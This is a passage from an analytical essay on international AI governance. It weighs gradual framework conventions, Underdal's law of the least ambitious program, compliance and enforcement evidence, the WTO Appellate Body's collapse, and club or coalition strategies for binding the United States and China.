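His account of Europe is more encouraging. By his count, the EU had gone through as many as five cycles of crisis by 2002 without settling into encapsulation. It stalled for long periods, but each ended in a wider commitment and sometimes a deeper one.

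Scholars of the euro crisis later called a similar pattern "failing forward". Governments agree only on what the most reluctant of them will accept, so the result is incomplete. The gaps cause a crisis, and governments then find it easier to fill some of them than to abandon the project. The euro began in 1999 without a common bank supervisor or a permanent rescue fund, and its members created both after the debt crisis that began in 2009. In this version of the gradualist case, the least willing power limits each step, but a series of steps can still go further than that power would have accepted at the start.

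But failing forward works only if governments would lose a lot by abandoning the agreement. Countries that shared a currency faced enormous losses if it collapsed. A government that walked away from an AI summit declaration would lose almost nothing, so a crisis would put little pressure on it to repair the declaration. Failing forward also works only if governments survive the failures and can learn from them, which is risky to assume for some of the dangers that the Bletchley governments described.

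### The framework convention

The legal version of the gradual method is the framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures first and leaves the detailed duties to later treaties, called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, contrasts it with separate treaties that each deal with one problem and do not provide for a successor.

A framework convention usually has three kinds of clause. The first sets the objectives of the whole series of treaties. The second commits the parties to act in general terms, for example to "take measures" or "develop policies". These vague duties are binding as soon as the convention is in force. The third kind creates a secretariat and a conference of the parties, which organises the negotiation of protocols. Normally only parties to the convention can join a protocol.

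The convention works much as neofunctionalism describes, but it depends less on surprise because governments know from the start that more specific rules should follow. They also commit to a fixed set of negotiating partners, which makes it harder for a powerful state to pick a different group for each issue. For a weaker state, the promise of a seat at later talks may be the best reason to join.

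Uncertainty is another argument for small steps. The Collingridge dilemma is that good rules for a new technology are hard to write before anyone knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology may be too established to control. A framework convention lets states build institutions early and settle the details once they know more. A detailed treaty drafted in haste could lock in the wrong rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

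The delay between a framework convention and its protocols varies widely. The ozone convention's first protocol followed four months after the convention entered into force, while the climate convention's took eleven years. The biodiversity convention's first protocol came ten years after the convention entered into force, and its second about twenty-one years after. At the pace of the first biodiversity protocol, a framework convention on AI that entered into force in 2030 would have its first detailed rules in 2040.

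Villalobos and Maas also cite an objection from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück. States tend to choose a framework convention when they cannot agree on anything more specific, and this disagreement persists when they negotiate a protocol. The convention's vague duties are meant as a minimum, but a reluctant government may treat them as all it has to do. Most framework conventions also lack strong provisions for carrying out and checking their rules, which some treaties on weapons of mass destruction include from the start.

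### Two designs for AI

Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention that would cover most international questions about AI, with vague duties where states disagree and specific ones where they already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent, since it set detailed rules for shipping waste and left liability to a later protocol.

They would make several other changes to the usual design. An existing or new institution should be able to verify compliance immediately. If states will not accept that, the convention should at least contain a basic verification system that the conference of the parties can strengthen without a new treaty. The convention should also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and reward compliance, for instance by making access to other members' markets depend on meeting common standards for managing risk.

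The market condition is the most promising of these because it could create the interest groups that political spillover depends on. Firms that had already paid to meet the standards would want their governments to hold competitors to the same standards.

The proposal is weaker in its account of what states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view that some types or uses of AI should be off limits. They suggest prohibiting, among other things, highly advanced systems capable of long-range planning. But states can endorse the resolutions' general language without accepting any particular ban. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a ban worded like this could affect existing products, and those companies' home governments would probably resist it.

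The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a fuller design. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about AI's future. It also sketches nine possible protocols on subjects such as access to AI tools, concentration of power, mass persuasion and military use.

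They would begin with a protocol on public safety. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

- Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Systems with tolerable but higher risk could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
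- Systems with unacceptable risk could not be built anywhere until adequate safeguards existed.

Besides the laboratory, the protocol could create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and an adjudicator for disputes. States would have to cooperate with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities on their territory. A core group could adopt the protocol first, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it must eventually apply everywhere.

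The two designs differ on when to introduce checks. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most institutions to the protocols so that states can agree on the convention quickly. Villalobos and Maas want verification in the convention itself, because otherwise it may take years to arrive. The CIGI order would be easier to get signed, but apart from a duty to keep negotiating, its first stage would add little to what states have already endorsed. Almost all the limits on developers are in the safety protocol, and the third tier would require the countries with the leading companies to hand over their most advanced work to a shared laboratory. Good procedure could get those countries to discuss sharing this work, but would not make them willing to do it.

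Some current proposals are more modest. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* set out a staged roadmap for the UN dialogue. The roadmap would give the talks a needed agenda, but they would still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### Which of Europe's conditions hold for AI

Spillover in Europe depended on close economic ties, a strong secretariat, a court and organised interests. The AI agreements have few of these, and most of the ones they have are in the wrong place to produce spillover.

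AI ties economies together because advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries and people around the world use the same models. But governments have often treated this dependence as a weakness, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Heavy trade is also not enough to produce institutions like the EU's, since North America and East Asia trade heavily and have nothing similar.

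Functional spillover would most plausibly start with the incident channel between the United States and China. To use it well, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident. They might then need a way to establish which model was involved, which would require records from the company that ran it. Each task would make the previous one more useful. However, the Trump administration is hostile to global governance of AI and is likely to watch for steps that lead to it, so it would have to value the channel enough to accept those steps anyway.

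None of the agreements has a secretariat comparable to the High Authority. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest because an established organisation supports it, but that organisation cannot fine companies.

No AI agreement has a court of its own either. The Council of Europe's European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints about a government's use of AI under the older human rights convention, but it has no general authority to enforce the AI treaty. Because a court was so important in Europe, the lack of one for AI may be the most serious of the four gaps.

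AI has many organised interests, and companies signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call. A company that sells the same model in many countries has a reason to prefer one set of rules. But European firms turned to Brussels because decisions there affected their profits, whereas international AI bodies decide almost nothing that matters to developers. AI companies therefore have more to gain by lobbying in Washington, Brussels or Beijing.

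A further condition is external security. Schmitter notes that another organisation, by which he evidently means NATO, was taking care of this for Europe. The six could bargain over coal and wheat without fearing that a concession would expose them to attack by one another. The United States and China have no such protector in common, and both see AI as a source of military power, so Hoffmann's objection is stronger for AI than for steel. Schmitter also lists democratic governments and citizens free to organise across borders, and an agreement that includes China would meet neither condition.

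Haas and Schmitter began testing their ideas outside Europe in 1964, with a joint article on Latin America. Schmitter then studied the Central American Common Market and the Latin American Free Trade Association. He concluded that conditions there were too weak, and changed too unevenly, to build momentum for sharply expanding scope and authority at the same time. In 2002 he saw no reason to expect newer attempts in Africa to turn out differently. Both Latin American schemes had a founding treaty in force and a permanent secretariat, which is more than most of the AI agreements have.

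## The view that the least willing power sets the limit

The two Latin American schemes had the institutions that gradualists hope for, but their member governments handed over little further authority. Pessimists argue that such stalls happen because an agreement needs the consent of every state that matters to it, so the state that wants the least decides how far it goes. In their view, signing a first agreement does not in itself change what that state wants, so the next round of talks ends in much the same place.

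### Underdal's law

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave this argument a general form in a 1980 book on managing the fisheries of the North-East Atlantic. Scholars now call it the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz trace it to three assumptions in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*: states usually decide by unanimity or consensus, they choose whatever they expect to serve them best, and they are indifferent to what the others gain. Underdal concluded that if states also judge a measure purely on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the ...".

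The condition about merits excludes side deals, and Underdal accepted that payments, pressure or persuasion sometimes change a reluctant state's position. In 1998 he also restricted the law to pivotal states, those the agreement cannot do without. A landlocked country, for example, is not pivotal to a fishing treaty because its refusal to join would not do the treaty much harm.

States use majority voting less than their treaties allow, even though it seems to offer a way around the limit set by the least willing state. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental regimes in which the formal rules call for unanimity or consensus in 47 percent of cases, but states decided that way in 79 percent. The main reason is probably that outvoting a state achieves little if the others still need its cooperation.

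Tsebelis similarly argues that existing rules get harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their aims diverge. But this does not imply that the least ambitious state gets its way. His theory also allows for several issues at once, whereas Underdal's law puts every proposal on a single scale. For example, one power might accept testing rules for AI only without foreign inspectors, while another, distrusting the first, might accept them only with inspectors. Both want testing, and neither is clearly less ambitious, but no package satisfies both.

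Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, concluded from the history of the European Community that large states have a veto in practice. In his theory, known as liberal intergovernmentalism, governments form their aims at home, mainly in response to powerful economic interests. They then bargain, and the governments that need a deal least get the most out of it. Large states can buy off small ones, but buying off another large state costs too much, so the result settles near the lowest common denominator of what the large states want. A large state still has to fear that the others will go ahead without it. In Moravcsik's account, this fear helped persuade Britain to accept more majority voting in the Single European Act.

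In *A New Statecraft?*, Moravcsik also questions the widespread belief that international officials decisively shape the bargains between governments. If he is right, cultivated spillover is a weak force, and a better secretariat for AI would not persuade a reluctant great power to concede much more.

### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. The strictness of international AI rules runs from 0 to 10. There are no rules yet, so if talks fail, each state gets the fallback of 0. Most states want 8, but one pivotal state, the holdout, wants 1.5. Every state dislikes a rule that is too strict as much as one that is too loose by the same amount.

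The holdout compares each proposal with the fallback of having no rules. A rule at 3 and the fallback are both 1.5 away from its aim, so 3 is the strictest rule it will accept. The others would accept much stricter rules, but that does not raise the limit.

The other states may not even get 3. Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of votes can affect the outcome, and their reasoning applies here. Suppose the two proposals are 1.5 and 2.9. If the states vote on 2.9 first, the holdout can veto it because it knows the others will then accept 1.5 over nothing. If they vote on 1.5 first, the others can veto it because they know the holdout will then accept 2.9 over nothing.

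Suppose the other states do get a rule set at 3. That rule is now the fallback, because it stays in force if later talks fail. The holdout already finds it too strict, so it rejects anything above 3. Later rounds of talks therefore fail to tighten the rule, however smoothly it works. The holdout can't loosen it either, because the other states will veto any attempt.

The process can restart if the holdout's aim changes or if refusing becomes worse for it. An accident or an election might move its aim to 4. The rule in force, at 3, would then be 1 too loose for it, so it would accept anything up to 5, which is 1 too strict. If its aim stayed at 1.5, the others might threaten to shut it out of a market that it values as much as 2 points of strictness. Keeping the rule at 3 and losing the market would be as bad for it as a rule at 5, so it would again accept anything up to 5. A payment of equal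 value for agreeing would have the same effect.

| Holdout's aim | Rule in force | Cost of refusing | Strictest rule it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None (0) | None | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | None | 3, so no change |
| 4 | 3 | None | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | None (0) | None | 8 |

The last row is a problem for gradualists because it shows that a small first step can reduce later bargaining power. If the states had made no first agreement and waited until the holdout's aim reached 4, they could have had the 8 that most of them wanted. The early rule at 3 gave the holdout a better fallback, and so less reason to accept a strict rule later.

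Waiting would also have left the world without rules in the meantime. If living under the first rule moved the holdout from 1.5 to 4, waiting would have achieved nothing. The dispute with gradualists is largely about whether weak rules change what reluctant states want.

### When a veto protects a rule

Requiring unanimity makes rules hard to strengthen, but it can also keep them from being weakened. Hovi and Sprinz give an example from the European Union's treaty talks of 1996 and 1997. A group of governments led by Britain wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, including its power to hold governments liable for breaking European law. They needed unanimous support and could not get it, so the court kept its powers.

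The UN Security Council's sanctions on Iraq worked in a similar way. In 1990 any permanent member could have vetoed them. Once they were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them, so the state most in favour of sanctions, rather than the least, could decide whether they continued. So even if small steps stall, an agreement with no expiry date and no easy exit may at least preserve the commitments already made.

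Reluctant states also sometimes give in. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious member in EU talks on pollution from large power stations and other combustion plants. The other members compensated its allies, which left Britain isolated, and it eventually conceded even though it still had a veto. By contrast, talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity because too many governments were reluctant, and they produced an ambitious rule only after the EU switched to majority voting.

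The British concession shows what it takes to move a holdout more than it refutes the pessimists. EU governments negotiate with each other constantly on many subjects and cannot easily leave, so a government that holds out alone on one subject is worse off in its other negotiations. Few international forums can put as much pressure on a government that refuses.

### What high compliance shows

Gradualists might point out that states mostly keep the promises they make, including in treaties with no penalties, which would suggest that they could keep more demanding promises too. Scholars now known as the managerial school argued along these lines in the early 1990s. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) traced most breaches to unclear wording, to governments that lacked the means to comply, or to social or economic changes that took time. It recommended better management through clearer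 rules, technical help and more openness about what each state was doing.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered that high compliance may only show that states promised what they would have done anyway, since they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. The paper compares states choosing treaties to school orchestras choosing music. A school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm counts the mistakes at concerts, and finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more than the rest. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that those orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

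Proponents of this view cite the SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It limited launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent between signing and 1985. Including the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, the total number of nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 percent. Whaling is another example. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that for most of the whaling treaties' history, governments set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though the Soviet Union falsified its figures. Putnam, in *Resurrecting Compliance*, points out that a state that does more than a treaty requires can reduce its efforts without breaking the treaty.

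Downs and his co-authors also had a theory of why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. They modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. For a 5 percent cut, each country can deter the other by threatening to restore its tariffs for two periods. Even a threat to restore tariffs forever can support a cut of at most about 37 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern is plausible wherever each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

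Two years later, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) presented data on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, while ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts and agencies. The strength of enforcement was closely correlated with depth (0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This evidence is only suggestive, because Downs measured depth crudely, by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement was signed. The correlation also doesn't show that penalties caused the change, because states that want a serious agreement may also be more willing to accept penalties.

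The managerial school could answer in several ways. Sanctions are costly, and usually only major powers can impose them, mostly on weaker states. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes Chayes and Chayes calling the effort to write deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time". Openness alone can deter cheating if a state gains only while its cheating stays secret. A related group, whom Downs calls transformationalists, argued that penalties do harm by keeping states from joining and by making relations among members adversarial.

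In their most important answer to the phrase "what they would have done anyway", Chayes and Chayes argued that governments partly work out their interests while negotiating a treaty. If so, a promise may look shallow at signing only because the talks had already changed what the government wanted.

Downs and colleagues concede part of this, writing that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In the worked example, those are changes in the holdout's aim. They object that nobody knows how to bring about such changes on purpose, while governments know how to write a penalty.

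A good record of compliance with weak treaties seems to be poor evidence that states would keep strict ones. Even if every government that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration kept to it perfectly, we would learn almost nothing about how they would treat a limit on training AI models. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, makes a similar complaint about environmental treaties, where governments usually set commitments first and put off enforcement until later. He considers the evidence for working in this order misleading and inapplicable to global warming.

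Governments can enforce an agreement without an international court, though. From 1954 to 1978 they limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then agreed to require equipment that reduced tankers' need to discharge oil. A port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. The new rule was easier to check and much more expensive to ignore, and compliance became almost perfect.

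### How one member disabled the trade court

Most of the world's governments have accepted stronger enforcement in trade than in any other field, so trade is a hard test for the pessimists. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty after the Second World War, let governments bring complaints before a panel. But the panel's report took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. GATT members authorised retaliation only once.

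The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this rule when it opened in 1995. From then on, a report took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser neither complied nor offered compensation, the winner could get permission to retaliate. Downs and colleagues cite the change as evidence for their theory, because governments strengthened enforcement in the same negotiations that deepened their commitments.

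Because governments could no longer block rulings, they also wanted some protection against bad ones. They created a standing Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. Its rulings were binding in the same way. For more than twenty years, the Body was probably the most powerful court that the great powers had accepted over their economic policies.

Members of the World Trade Organization had given up their veto over rulings, but each could still block appointments to the Appellate Body, because its judges were appointed by consensus to four-year terms. American governments complained that the body was inventing obligations, especially on duties against underpriced imports, and that it missed its deadlines. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. When two more terms ended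 in December 2019, only one judge remained, and the body could no longer hear new appeals. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, and the body has not functioned since 2019.

World Trade Organization panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the panel's ruling without legal effect. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and the United States, India and Indonesia have all done it.

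In 2020 some members, including the EU, China, Canada and Brazil, set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among them, and they accept the result as binding. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The United States, which disabled the original court, has stayed out, so the arrangement does not cover disputes with it.

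This history is worse for gradualists than the worked example suggests. In that example, the holdout could not loosen a rule already in force because the others would veto the change. The United States could not have abolished the Appellate Body by vote either, but it did not need to. The judges' terms expired on their own, and without a new agreement the court was left with no judges.

A clause keeping Appellate Body members in office until their successors arrived, like the one for judges at the International Court of Justice, could have prevented this outcome. The United States would then have had to defy the body's rulings openly or leave the WTO, and either would have been more damaging to it than withholding consent to appointments. It might still have chosen one of them. An AI inspectorate would be open to the same kind of blocking if its staff, budget or mandate needed regular renewal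 by consensus, because each renewal would give every member a new veto.

### Why two countries can each block AI rules

AI capability is concentrated in the United States and China, which makes them the pivotal states. The strongest public models at the end of 2026 come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models are Chinese and are some months behind. The gap in computing power appears to be larger. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A comparison of two sites is only a rough guide to the national totals.

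The United States has the more obvious veto. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that most agreements would be a farce without it, because most frontier models are built there and it controls much of the supply chain for computing power. It also has little to lose by refusing. If Americans wanted stricter rules for their companies, they could pass them at home, and most of what the United States wants from other governments, such as manufacturing, military bases and intelligence, has nothing to do with AI rules.

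China's veto is less direct. A treaty that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would still cover most of the strongest models. But the longer it held American companies back, the more Chinese ones could catch up, and people everywhere can already download Chinese models. An American government would probably refuse strict limits on those terms. China can therefore block a strict agreement by staying out, even though its companies are behind. This veto is weaker against milder rules, because testing a model before release sets a leading company back much less than not training it.

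Leicht also expects efforts led by anyone else to fail. Countries that followed a Chinese initiative would risk losing access to American chips and models. The World AI Cooperation Organization is a partial test of this prediction. It has attracted more members than his argument might suggest, but none from the G7, and it does not ask them to accept any limits on AI. He also argues that middle powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to constrain the two leaders. He seems to understate their leverage, since the most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan and the machines needed to make them come from a single Dutch company. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American protection and are unlikely to use that leverage against Washington.

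Verification is a further obstacle because it would expose things both powers guard closely. To verify limits on AI, outsiders might need access to a company's training process, the model itself or records of its computing power. Leicht adds that in China's case, they might also look into smuggled chips. Researchers have made progress on verification methods, but he thinks the methods are still unacceptable to governments this suspicious of each other.

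Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Global AI governance*. They think that having only a few major AI powers should in theory help, since an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. A field like global health needs many more participants. Tsebelis's work supports this, as change should be easier with fewer veto players. But the major AI powers see the technology as a source of economic and military advantage, and their rivalry has damaged trust. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

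Roberts and colleagues add that international institutions themselves work poorly. They have more members and harder problems than their founders planned for, and their mandates overlap, so governments and companies can choose whichever forum suits them. Vague principles also hide disagreements. For example, all G20 members endorsed fairness in AI, but the EU and China interpret fairness very differently for facial recognition.

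Roberts and colleagues disagree with Leicht on how to respond. They recommend gradually strengthening the existing bodies and coordinating them better, because work can continue in one forum while another is stuck. They point to climate policy, which shifted towards action by many separate governments, cities and companies after the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009. Their evidence on AI is less encouraging. More than a year after UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed tools into practice.

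Leicht would mostly give up on agreements made in advance. He argues that governments keep revising their view of how much AI matters, and that each revision can undo a compromise officials reached earlier. The EU's AI Act nearly failed this way when heads of government took an interest late. He expects narrow deals to be made quickly after a shock, and wants people to draft them now so that leaders can use them in a crisis. He considers the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme the most useful precedent. It dealt with one risk from one country, and China and Russia joined a US-led effort, though the deal did not last. He also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford an arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

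In the terms of the worked example, Leicht is waiting for the holdout's aim to change. This fits the record of 2026 fairly well, since Washington agreed with Beijing on an incident channel while rejecting anything broader. But a sudden change of aims does not guarantee a lasting deal. Downs and colleagues use the same naval treaty as an example of deliberate cheating. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were each close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. According to one historian they cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

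## The view that a willing group should begin and admit others later

States that want strict rules can adopt them among themselves without waiting for a holdout to change its mind, then admit other governments when they are ready to accept the rules. In the worked example, a weak first agreement gave the reluctant state a comfortable fallback and made later talks harder. A group that starts without that state can set a strict rule before discussing membership.

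### Why it may pay to start small

The best-known model for this view comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They observed that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Of the possible reasons, they stressed a strategic one: an agreement that starts small can end up deeper than one that included everybody from the beginning.

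The model has 31 states that differ in how strict a common rule they want. Every member follows the same rule, and changing it takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 votes if all 31 belong. If the states are ranked from the one that wants the strictest rule to the one that wants the loosest, the first 21 can tighten any rule that is looser than the 21st state wants. Likewise, the 11th through 31st can loosen any rule that is stricter than the 11th state wants. A rule between those two levels stays in place because neither side has enough votes to change it. A treaty that all 31 states write together will probably start near the middle of this range, at the level the 16th state wants.

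Suppose every state then gradually comes to want a stricter rule. At first nothing changes, because the 21st state still finds the existing rule strict enough. Once it no longer does, the rule tightens, but only as far as that state wants. The rule therefore remains less strict than most members would accept.

If the states that most want oversight begin alone, they start with a much stricter rule and can admit each of the others once it wants similarly strict oversight. The two-thirds requirement now favours the founders, because newcomers who find the rule too strict cannot loosen it without that majority.

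The table compares the two approaches using invented numbers. At the start, the state that wants the strictest rule wants a strictness of 31, the next wants 30, and so on down to 1. Seven states start the small treaty and set its rule at the level their middle member wants. Each time states come to want stricter rules, the members admit every state that wants a rule at least as strict as the current one, then tighten the rule as far as two thirds of the members will support.

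| Rise in what every state wants | Rule in the treaty of all 31 | Rule in the treaty begun by seven | Members of the treaty begun by seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 28 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 9 |
| 10 | 21 | 34 | 11 |
| 15 | 26 | 38 | 13 |

The small treaty is stricter throughout, but it grows slowly because its members keep tightening its rule. After states' preferred strictness has risen by 15, the treaty still leaves out 18 states, which have no duties at all. If the members had kept the rule at 28, the treaty would have had 19 members by then. The group can become both strict and large quickly only if the latecomers' preferences move closer to the founders'. A rise that leaves the latecomers equally far behind does not help much.

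Downs, Rocke and Barsoom took their evidence from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The EU is the clearer example. Its six founders had a customs union and a court before the first new members joined in 1973, and applicants had to accept the existing rules. Governments have also acted as though enlargement could weaken cooperation. According to *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), Britain traditionally preferred a larger EU with looser coordination, while France and Germany were wary of enlarging it before they had completed the currency union.

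Stone and colleagues read the 1998 evidence as suggesting that gradual growth explains the depth of the EU and of some environmental institutions. That covers only some environmental institutions, and twenty agreements are a small sample. Governments also chose how many states to invite, and some may have kept the group small because they already wanted a demanding agreement. The comparison therefore can't easily separate the effect of starting small from its causes.

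### Whether breadth has to cost depth

The political scientist Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the model's result depends on requiring every member to follow the same rule. He imagines three countries that pollute a shared sea, two of them keen to clean it up. Letting those two pollute more would not make a treaty more attractive to the third, which wants freedom for its own polluters. A treaty that sets a looser limit for the third country than for the other two can leave all three better off.

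He also worked through an example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. The state that drafts the treaty gets somewhat better terms than the rest.

| | Treaty of all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting state emits | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Three other keen states emit, each | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state emits | 1.34 | 2.00 |
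| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Three of the four keen states cut more when the reluctant state takes part, because its cuts give them something in return for their own. Excluding it therefore leaves the agreement with fewer members and smaller cuts from most of them.

However, the fifth state would do slightly better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. He acknowledges this limitation, which is serious for AI because the United States and China can refuse an agreement without stopping others from making one. He shows that a reluctant power is worth including on looser terms if it is willing to join, but not how the others could persuade it to.

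A later study of trade found the pattern that Downs and his co-authors predicted. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) uses data on imports between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012 to estimate how much joint membership of the GATT, and later the WTO, increased trade. In 1948, when only ten countries had been members for most of the year, joint membership raised trade by about 20 percent. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero by the mid-1960s, when the GATT had about 60 members. When the WTO began in 1995 with 98 members, the effect was about 48 percent, but it had also faded by 2005, when the WTO had roughly 148 members.

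Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of deciding by consensus. Each new member could block new rules, so governments that had cut their tariffs could still protect their industries in ways the existing rules did not cover, for example by keeping their currencies cheap. More members also meant more governments that could use a veto to obstruct enforcement.

These results are suggestive but not conclusive. Under a stricter statistical method, the pattern remained for the WTO but disappeared for the GATT, which seemed to have no positive effect at any size. Membership also grew almost every year, so although the estimates allow for changes within each country, they cannot easily separate the effect of more members from other reasons why belonging might have mattered less over time.

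The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bearce and colleagues accept that the GATT was probably both the broadest and the deepest trade agreement when it began. They object to adding members that each gain a veto. A large founding group could still cooperate deeply if its members had different duties and could change the rules by majority vote.

AI rules could easily give different states different duties. States with large data centres could accept inspections, for instance, while the rest reported incidents and controlled exports. The framework instrument with annexes that the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed in January 2026 could set out these duties. It would be much harder to give the United States and China different limits on training, because either would see a looser limit for the other as a military advantage. Rules for a common test also need to be nearly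 identical across states, or developers could not use one result everywhere.

Stone and colleagues add that the depth of cooperation depends on how dominant the leader is. In their model, the largest state proposes how much each member should contribute. A dominant leader tends to gather a small group that contributes a lot, and to build institutions for it. A weaker leader gathers a broader group that contributes less. Members can also withhold benefits from outsiders, which makes staying out less attractive but takes effort to organise. A group of middle powers has no dominant state, so on this account it is more likely than its supporters hope to end up broad and shallow.

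### Proposals for AI clubs and coalitions

Several AI agreements have already started small and added members later. The OECD's recommendation on AI had 47 adherents in 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Friends Group that the G7 launched for its voluntary Hiroshima process on advanced AI came to include 54 states and the EU. But neither expansion started from a strict rule, so they show that AI clubs can attract members, not that the members will do much.

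Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) recommends starting with smaller meetings that test solutions and build trust, then taking those solutions to larger gatherings. It favours meetings led by scientists, including scientists from China, partly because they are less tied to national prestige.

A club for testing AI models is the most natural candidate for this approach. Governments already have a network of AI safety institutes, though *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) classifies it as a club that selects members by their values, in contrast to the Chinese-led organisation's open membership. Selecting members this way could weaken the case for starting small, because in the model of Downs and his co-authors, a state can join as soon as it wants the rule. A club that also requires democracy would keep China out even if China accepted every safety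 test.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a rule that all members of such a club could adopt. As *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises it, governments would require outside testing of models above a computing threshold. They could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate those dangers. A government without its own frontier developer could use this power only to keep a model out of its own market.

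Other proposals would make access to something valuable depend on compliance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests building tamper-resistant monitoring modules into AI chips so that manufacturers could sell to more countries and governments could check how buyers used the chips. This would give outsiders a reason to accept oversight, but it would need the cooperation of the American companies that design most of the leading chips, and so probably of the US government.

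*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) combines conditional access with the opposite order of membership, in which all the major powers join first. They would join at "level zero", an agreement that covers only the prevention of AI catastrophes and does not mention human rights. Willing members could later add optional protocols, which would let them move ahead without outvoting anyone. The organisation would keep a register of the software interfaces through which other programs use advanced AI, and could deny access to those who broke its rules. But people can run downloadable models on their own machines without such an interface. Governments would also have a veto over the basic standards, so reluctant powers could keep these weak.

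The most ambitious plan, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, is for middle powers to form a coalition to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and refuse AI services from outside the coalition. If a country kept crossing agreed limits, they would escalate to sanctions and eventually full economic isolation. As more states joined, staying out would do a country more harm, until each superpower feared being the last one outside.

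The coalition's agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada together have only about 9 percent of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other very populous countries to meet the population condition.

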